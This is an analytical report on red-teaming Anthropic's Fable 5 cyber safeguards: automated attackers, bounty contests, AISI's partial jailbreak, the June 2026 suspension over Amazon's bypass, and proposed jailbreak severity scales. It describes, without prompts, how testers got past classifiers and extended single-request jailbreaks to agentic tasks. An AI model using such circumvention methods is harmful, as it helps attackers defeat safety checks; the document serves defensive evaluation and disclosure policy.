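In the easiest test, the developer's staff run the product on ordinary hacking benchmarks without trying to evade the safeguards. The safeguards fail if the model makes progress. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's launch tests, which SC Media reported as a block rate of 100%. On ExploitBench, however, the classifiers didn't flag three of the 410 runs. Anthropic doesn't explain these three, but the model may have failed in them without being blocked.

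OpenAI's August test of its standard product had a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced security requests. A safeguard that failed such a test would stop nobody, but passing is weak evidence that it would stop people who keep trying after the first refusal.

An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested Fable 5 with harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, either alone or combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model complied with none of them, and the partner found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested.

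This test used single requests rather than long tasks, and its techniques were already public, so Anthropic could have prepared for them. AISI needed only a few hours with Fable 5 to develop a jailbreak that got it to answer single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A score of zero against known techniques is therefore a poor guide to how well a product will resist new ones.

### An automated attacker

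Anthropic also built a program that attacks its models automatically. It uses a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards to try to get a guarded model to complete a short hacking task within 400 turns. If it is blocked, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The safeguards fail the test if the guarded model completes the task.

The attacker succeeded at 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7. SC Media reports rates of 56.6% for Opus 4.8 and 5.4% for Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining successes a serious weakness because most of the tasks are simple, and some involve little more than encrypting files on a remote server. At launch, the company had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

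The test is harder on the safeguards than real use in one respect, because the attacker can be blocked hundreds of times without losing its account. But the attacker is also an older and weaker model than the one it attacks, which makes the test easier. A better attacker might succeed more often, so 5.4% is not an upper limit.

In September, Anthropic removed two tasks from the test, added seven and improved its checks for cheating. It then ran the revised test again on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, eight times each, and found them about equally robust. The September results can't be compared with the 5.4% from June because the test changed.

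### Contests with prizes

Anthropic offered to pay outsiders for jailbreaks they found, in a bug bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI models. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards much like Fable 5's, while a smaller private group attacked Fable 5 itself. Participants could write the system prompt and use other AI models, as long as the model under attack did all the key intellectual work.

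By June 5, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts. Two succeeded, each on a single task, and both tasks were among the simpler ones with more legitimate uses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The private contest received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. This contest was so difficult that Anthropic began paying testers by the hour to keep them interested.

The launch announcement summarised this as no universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing". In the system card, Anthropic more cautiously estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took "on the order of" 1,000 hours. People therefore spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The estimate implies an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many must have been brief.

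Anthropic lists further limits. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A criminal with a paid API account could do both. The private contest was also short, and Anthropic's checks on who could join kept it small.

Outsiders can still report problems after a release. Anthropic now accepts possible security jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

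### Hired security firms

Anthropic also pays specialist firms to attack the safeguards. In June, they mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Results published in June 2026 | Results for Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
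| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task; no success | Over 6,700 prompts; nothing usable in an attack |
| ALICE | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests | – |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | – | No working exploit in 24 scenarios; useful answers to 2 of 200 questions |

The Firefox exploit is the most serious of the June results. Trajectory Labs had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The same gap in Fable 5's safeguards could have been much more useful to an attacker, because the model beneath Fable 5 completes about ten times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 does.

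When safeguards are tested on a weaker model, an attacker may get past them and still fail because the model can't complete the task. The attempt then counts as a success for the safeguards. Anthropic reduced this problem by choosing easy tasks, but that left the hardest exploits, where Fable 5's safeguards matter most, less tested.

In September, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that in all 11 the model had given only help that its policy allows. In four of these sessions the testers produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real goal.

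Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the testers could have got these four exploits elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't present this as a measurement, but it would be easy to check by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone. If it failed, the exploits would have depended on Fable 5.1's permitted help.

Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its security safeguards as strong, and the Anthropic product page calls them robust but gives no red-teaming figures. The results for Fable 5.1 are only a rough guide to the newer product, because it needs a new probe and its underlying model is more capable.

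### Government testers

AISI received the final launch version of Fable 5's security safeguards and could test them as it liked. Its red-teamers combined manual and automated attacks with questions from security experts. Their first jailbreak worked for single requests, and they spent about two more days extending it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. The extended jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete one.

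AISI described these results as interim findings from a short trial, and it was still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic therefore released the product knowing that a skilled team had a partly working jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that outside testers had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far" and that AISI had made progress towards one. The limit to long-form tasks is important because AISI had bypassed the safeguards on single requests within hours.

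Anthropic's standard was that the safeguards hold out for several days, and whether they met it depends on what counts as holding out. A jailbreak that works only for single answers probably gives an attacker less of Fable 5's advantage over Anthropic's other models, since Anthropic says that advantage grows with the length and complexity of the task. But a single answer could still contain a valuable step in an exploit, and the attacker could finish the rest by hand or with another model.

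After the disruption to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic also announced closer work with the US government on new pre-release tests.

### What a clean result proves

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is

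(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. If p were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If testers fail to bypass a safeguard in 1,000 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is therefore only modest reassurance against an attacker who can try as often as the testers did.

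By the same rule, the 2,000 failed submissions in the private contest would be consistent with a success rate of up to 0.15%, and Gray Swan's 24 scenarios without a working exploit with a rate of up to about 12%. Both figures are valid only if the attackers and tasks in the test resemble those the product will face, which is doubtful when criminals have access to the API that contestants lack.

Assuming that attempts are independent is even less accurate for skilled testers, because they learn from their failures. Suppose a jailbreak needs two ideas, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding each one. A tester who guesses blindly has to find both in the same attempt, which happens once in 10,000 attempts on average, so 1,000 attempts would all fail about 90% of the time. But if the tester can tell when the first idea works, they can keep it and look for the second, and will need about 200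 attempts on average, 100 for each idea.

AISI's testers first found a jailbreak for single requests, then extended it to longer tasks. If they had stopped after the first day, the safeguards would have appeared to hold on longer tasks, even though the testers had already done part of the work needed to break them.

Attempts can also be too similar. If 1,000 attempts consist of 50 ideas with 20 slight variations each, and the variations of an idea all succeed or fail together, the test covers only 50 independent cases. The upper bound is then about 6% per idea rather than 0.3% per attempt.

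Once a jailbreak works, the attacker can reuse it and share it, so the success rate may jump from near zero to near 100% until the developer repairs the safeguard. An average over many failed attempts doesn't show this jump. A more useful test measures how much time, skill and money the first success takes, and whether the developer would notice the attack before then. Such a test also fits Anthropic's stated aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly better.

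### Why hours are a poor measure

Hours are an imprecise measure of the effort an attack takes, because 1,000 hours could mean 1,000 beginners trying for an hour each or six experts working together for a month. The beginners would probably repeat the same obvious ideas, while the experts could build on what they had learned. An automated attacker can also make far more attempts in an hour than a person can.

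AISI reached its partial success after a few hours and about two more days. If that was roughly 20 working hours per person, it would have needed about 50 people to match the public contest's 1,000 hours. It almost certainly used fewer people, yet it got further against Fable 5 than the contestants did against Opus 4.8.

AISI warned against comparing Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models by how much time and effort its testing took. Some of that time went into substantially adapting its methods to long tasks, work it won't have to repeat. The next product could therefore take less time to break even if its safeguards were equally good.

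A more informative report would describe the testers' experience and access, how many different approaches they tried, and when each partial success came. If they were still making progress on the last day, they might have bypassed the safeguards with more time. Experts running out of ideas within a week is better evidence that the safeguards work than a large number of hours spent testing.

### Testing both kinds of error

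A product that refused every request about computers would pass all of these tests but be useless to the shop's engineer. Developers who compete only on how much they block can improve their scores by making their safeguards less accurate.

The 1.5% completion rate in OpenAI's August test is hard to interpret because the same requests could come from thieves, whom the model should refuse, or from penetration testers, whom it should help. Scale AI's study of student defenders is also limited, because it included only legitimate requests and a model that helped everyone would have had a perfect score.

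A two-sided test uses both harmful and legitimate tasks and reports the error rate for each. The tasks should be matched, so that they differ only in what makes one of them harmful. For the online shop, the legitimate task might be to repair the missing invoice check and write a test for the repair. The harmful task, which involves the same code and flaw, might be to write a script that copies every customer's invoices and hides the theft from the shop's monitoring. Without matching, a crude filter could do well by blocking requests that are long or contain alarming words.

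With invented figures, three products might compare as follows:

| Product | Harmful tasks blocked (c) | Legitimate tasks blocked (f) | c − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Cautious | 99% | 40% | 59 points |
| More precise | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

If a test measures only the share of harmful requests blocked, a product that blocks every request gets the top score, even though it is useless. Subtracting the share of legitimate requests blocked gives that product a score of zero, the same as a product that blocks nothing. This score treats allowing a harmful request and blocking a legitimate one as equally bad, which they rarely are, so developers should publish both rates and let readers weigh them.

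Anthropic publishes results for both malicious and legitimate security requests. In its Claude Code test, for example, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but also more legitimate ones. A test of malicious requests alone would have shown only the improvement. However, the Claude Code test leaves out the classifiers.

The Fable 5.1 card reports tests of each product's complete safeguards. Anthropic measured how many harmful examples the safeguards flagged and how often they blocked searches for flaws in binaries, searches for flaws in source code, and purely defensive work such as repairs and incident response. Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged all the harmful examples and blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. They also resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's, so the designers seem to have reduced mistaken blocks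 without letting through much more harmful use.

The two sides aren't closely matched, though. Anthropic took the defensive examples from real traffic to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. People who had given up asking those models for security help would be missing from the sample. The grading model could also have excluded the ambiguous requests that most often cause defenders trouble.

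The scores also depend on the developer's policy, so the same behaviour can get a different score when the policy changes. When Fable refuses to write the shop tester's script, for example, the block counts as correct because Anthropic intends it. In June, Anthropic also intended the safeguards to block searches for subtle flaws in source code, but under the September policy blocking them is an error. Part of Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 on such searches therefore reflects a new definition of what the safeguards should stop. An outside tester could make versions and companies easier to compare by keeping one fixed set of tasks and publishing the results for each type of work separately.

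## Judging and repairing a reported bypass

Testing before release can't find every bypass, so a developer also has to decide what to do when someone reports one after release. Anthropic faced this decision three days after it launched Fable 5. The company and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the reported bypass was, and there was no accepted way to measure the danger.

### From launch to suspension

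Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the first public claim of a jailbreak came almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the hacker had got around some of the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, which work separately. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

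A more consequential report came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude models through its cloud service. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials in the Trump administration. According to The Decoder, executives from other technology companies also raised concerns.

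On Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model, a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026). The source said nobody had mentioned a national security threat before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Just after 5 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls. According to a later Fortune article (2026), the company needed government approval before it could offer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

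The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted to block use by Americans too and used export controls as the legal tool (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

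On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### Two readings of the Amazon report

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately repair the bypass and disable access.

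Anthropic told officials that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could do the same work, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. The company later tested the second claim and reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already several months old.

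Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but unlike most of the people arguing about the report, she had read it.

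Moussouris also wrote, in a blog post that Willison (2026) quotes, that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, because the testers know the right answers and reveal nothing new to attackers. But it limits what Anthropic's comparison can establish. If a weaker model finds the same flaws, Fable 5 gave the researchers no special advantage in that test, but the same technique might still give an attacker one on code with subtle flaws that nobody has found yet.

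On OSS-Fuzz, the model beneath Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 at finding flaws by at least 18.5 percentage points. A bypass that worked on every search could have given an attacker that whole advantage, and one that also worked for difficult exploits would have been far more useful.

Anthropic was mostly judging what the researchers had obtained, while officials may have been worried about what someone else could obtain in the same way. To settle this, a tester would have to use the technique on hard targets, where Fable 5 without safeguards does much better than its rivals, and check whether it still outperformed them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the only comparison it describes uses the flaws in Amazon's report.

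The published evidence still favors Anthropic's reading. The government has released no example of a dangerous result from the bypass. It is also odd that this report led to a ban when Anthropic's launch documents described something that sounds at least as serious. The UK AI Security Institute had got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and had made progress on longer attacks.

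### What the suspension did to defenders

Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that losing access could slow the people who find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. Willison thought it absurd to treat the behaviour as a danger, because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

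Stokel-Walker gives two examples of the work at stake. Mozilla said its Firefox team used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in version 150 of the browser. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large share of web traffic, tested a Mythos model on critical parts of its own systems. The model combined minor flaws into more serious ones and wrote proofs of concept to check whether an attacker could use them.

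These examples argue more strongly against suspending Mythos 5 than against suspending Fable 5. Fable's classifiers were supposed to stop much of what Cloudflare did, and a flagged request would have gone to Opus 4.8, which remained on sale throughout. Without Fable 5, an ordinary defender mainly lost a better model for reading code and writing fixes. An organisation that had just received Mythos 5 also lost help with finding and testing flaws, although it had permission for that work and had used no bypass.

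Swire's broader objection is that American security depends partly on the security of allied countries, so it suffers if their banks and power companies can't use the best tools to examine their own systems. Swire compares the order with the rules of the early 1990s that treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The Clinton administration later loosened many of those rules.

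The suspension also showed customers that they can lose access to a hosted model in an afternoon. A security team that builds its procedures around one has to plan for that, whichever side was right about the bypass. Stokel-Walker suggests that some organisations, especially outside the United States, may turn to weaker tools or Chinese models instead.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic maintained that the bypass was nearly harmless but repaired it anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

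The new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence about how well the classifier stops a different technique that leads to the same result.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more. Some increase was to be expected because, by Anthropic's account, the technique had produced only routine defensive work, and a classifier trained to block such work will also flag requests from people who do it every day.

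Whether this was a good trade depends on the earlier disagreement. In the formula F − max(P, A), a repair lowers P. If A is already at least as high as P, lowering P takes nothing from an attacker, who will use the alternative. On Anthropic's reading of the Amazon report, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers and did little for security. It did help to end the ban, which probably mattered more to most customers than the requests they lost. If officials were right that the technique could reach further, the repair was also worthwhile as a security measure.

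Researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of their opinion doesn't extend to the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, states that CAISI verified it. If that summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had banned the product while it still had the old safeguards.

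Fable 5 also did well in an outside test after the repair. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, estimated the cost to an attacker of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI published no matching result for Fable 5 before the repair, so the test can't show whether the new classifier made a difference. Safeguards that hold in one test can also still be bypassed. Within a week, FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote an article mentioning a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

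By September, the repair had lost much of its purpose. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to allow searches for flaws in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. Only the exploit demonstration would still clearly count as a bypass.

### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of a common standard. In its post on Fable 5's return, it sorted jailbreaks into rough groups. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that the safeguards block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

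The meaning of "jailbreak" changed during the month. When Anthropic answered Pliny the Liberator, it said that a true jailbreak had to give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The later definition also includes minor jailbreaks, which don't have to give that much help. This wider definition is more useful because people can agree that someone got past a safeguard and then argue separately about how much it matters.

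For that second argument, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (only of informational interest) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes.

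| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
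| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain is how much the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the user has to be at using language models. A technique that only an expert in prompting could use might still produce an exploit that very few hackers could write.

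Anthropic also rates the capability gain lower when much of a jailbroken model's output is wrong, because the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. For example, if the model reports 50 vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker has to work out which two.

The scorer starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. A technique that only gets Fable 5 to notice the online shop's missing invoice check would be CJS-0, since many other models would notice it too. If the gain is above zero, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The developer may then raise that level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include the lack of any quick repair, the possibility of combining the jailbreak with another one, and an especially dangerous output, such as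 a new critical flaw in widely used software.

The zero rule makes the first decision very important, because a small disagreement about whether attackers gain a little or nothing can become a large disagreement about severity. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a technique scores 2 for breadth, 3 for ease and 4 for discoverability because newspapers have described it. If it scores 1 for capability gain, the total is 10 out of a possible 16. If it scores 0, the other nine points don't count and the jailbreak is merely informational.

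Adding the scores can also rank techniques oddly. A technique that gives a slight capability gain but is broad, easy and public could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that produces expert-level exploits for a single kind of flaw, needs a lot of skill and is still secret could score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Most defenders would probably worry more about the second. The developer can correct the lower score by raising the level, but the draft provides no way to correct the higher one.

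Anthropic says it will match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the most severe, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test the repairs.

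### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to log their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on vulnerable servers. Companies around the world hurried to find and repair the affected systems.

Anthropic imagines a jailbreak in December 2021 that got an AI model to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of servers that nobody knew how to protect. A jailbreak that got a model to find the same flaw today would be CJS-0. The capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is famous and every vulnerability scanner now detects it.

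The letters from the formula make the comparison more exact. Let P be the success rate of the guarded product before the jailbreak and P′ its success rate afterwards. An attacker who always uses the best available option gains

max(P′, A) − max(P, A).

Suppose the guarded product never reveals the flaw and the jailbroken one finds it 90% of the time. In December 2021, A was 0, so the jailbreak would have gained an attacker 90 percentage points. Today any scanner finds the flaw, so A is practically 100% and the gain is 0.

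A severity score should be dated, because open-weight models match many of the leading models' abilities within months. A jailbreak that deserves a high score in June may deserve a low one by winter. A developer with several jailbreaks to repair should start with those that still give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere.

The example also has a weakness that matters for cases like Amazon's. Finding a flaw that is already public scores zero for capability gain, yet responsible testers prefer public flaws because demonstrating them does no harm. If a technique can get a model to find Log4Shell, it might also get the model to find the next flaw of that kind, which no scanner detects. A scorer who looks only at the demonstration will rate the technique too low. The draft refers to the capabilities that a jailbreak unblocks, so a careful scorer should ask what else the technique could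 find, but answering that takes further testing and some guesswork.

### Other scales

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that the government do the scoring. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try the attack on models from different companies. This would have been a good way to settle the argument over Amazon's report, because the public evidence lacks variants and comparisons.

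CNAS's scale also has four axes. Universality and "unlocks", meaning the danger of what the model reveals, roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. Diffusion covers how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth axis, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth would separate the UK institute's first jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked for single requests, from the later version that partly worked on longer tasks. Anthropic's draft has no direct counterpart to depth, so that difference could affect the score only indirectly, for example by raising the capability gain.

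CNAS recommends that the government match its response to the severity of the jailbreak, from fixing that one jailbreak to limiting access to verified users or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. In June, officials went almost directly to cutting off public access.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the CJS draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. The newsletter expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that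 can change a company's live systems.

The criticism is fair for a company that builds a product on someone else's model and worries about outsiders manipulating it. It matters less for the problem the CJS scale addresses, in which attackers use their own accounts to get help attacking other people. What they can do with the answer depends on their own tools and targets, not on the deploying company's systems.

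In November, a wider industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the proposal may well have grown out of the CJS draft. The proposal doesn't commit the Forum's members to publishing scores for their own products.

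### Developers as their own judges

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale but object to developers grading their own failures. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks, so admitting to a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Companies that use private criteria can also reach very different verdicts on similar jailbreaks. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for repairs.

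Anthropic's draft partly answers this objection by publishing the criteria and barring a developer from lowering a level once it has added up the scores. But the developer still chooses the scores, including the zero for capability gain that stops the process. The Amazon case shows why this matters, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to find that Fable 5 had revealed nothing special and also ran the comparison that supported this finding.

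Capability gain is the easiest of the four scores for an outsider to check. A tester can give the same code to other models and see whether they find the same flaws, without knowing how the jailbreak worked. If Anthropic gave an independent laboratory the code from Amazon's report, the laboratory could repeat the comparison and add harder examples. Checking breadth or ease would be harder, because the tester would need the jailbreak itself.

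Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeals process in which an independent expert applies the published criteria. A developer would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in public statistics. Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, score them, notify every affected company and agree on a publication date. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has done this for software flaws since 1988. The newsletter Resilient Cyber raises a similar concern about a scale maintained by the companies it rates. Its author would prefer to see the scale at an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

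A neutral scorer would also be useful when a government overstates a danger. In June, Anthropic could offer officials only its own assessment and that of a reviewer it had picked. Officials might have given more weight to a credible outside score, though it is unclear whether it would have changed a decision they made within a day.

### Where to send a report

People who find jailbreaks need a good way to report them. When Fable 5 returned, it got a HackerOne programme for reporting possible security jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but they may publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

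Anthropic's jailbreak programme covering biological and chemical weapons is very different. It pays for successful jailbreaks but accepts only selected participants, who need the company's consent to discuss jailbreaks, even repaired ones. OpenAI's equivalent has similar restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened its security programme because of pressure after the ban, not because hacking is the greater danger.

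Publishing a working jailbreak before the company fixes the weakness would help attackers, but preventing that doesn't require a permanent ban on discussion. Such a ban can keep a researcher from warning a second company, and it hides from customers how often safeguards fail. Software researchers traditionally wait a few months before publishing. The same arrangement could work for jailbreaks if researchers described the weakness in general terms and left out the prompts and the harmful answers.

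Lack of payment may also discourage people from reporting. A serious jailbreak can take skilled testers days or weeks to develop, and Anthropic itself has argued that people who can't get paid well for one legitimately might sell it to criminals. An unpaid programme will probably attract reports of simple bypasses that users find by accident, but fewer of the difficult ones that matter most.

Other companies may have no suitable channel for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relied on feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe how a jailbreak works. Google helped draft the severity scale, but it can't score reports that it never receives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted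 evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.
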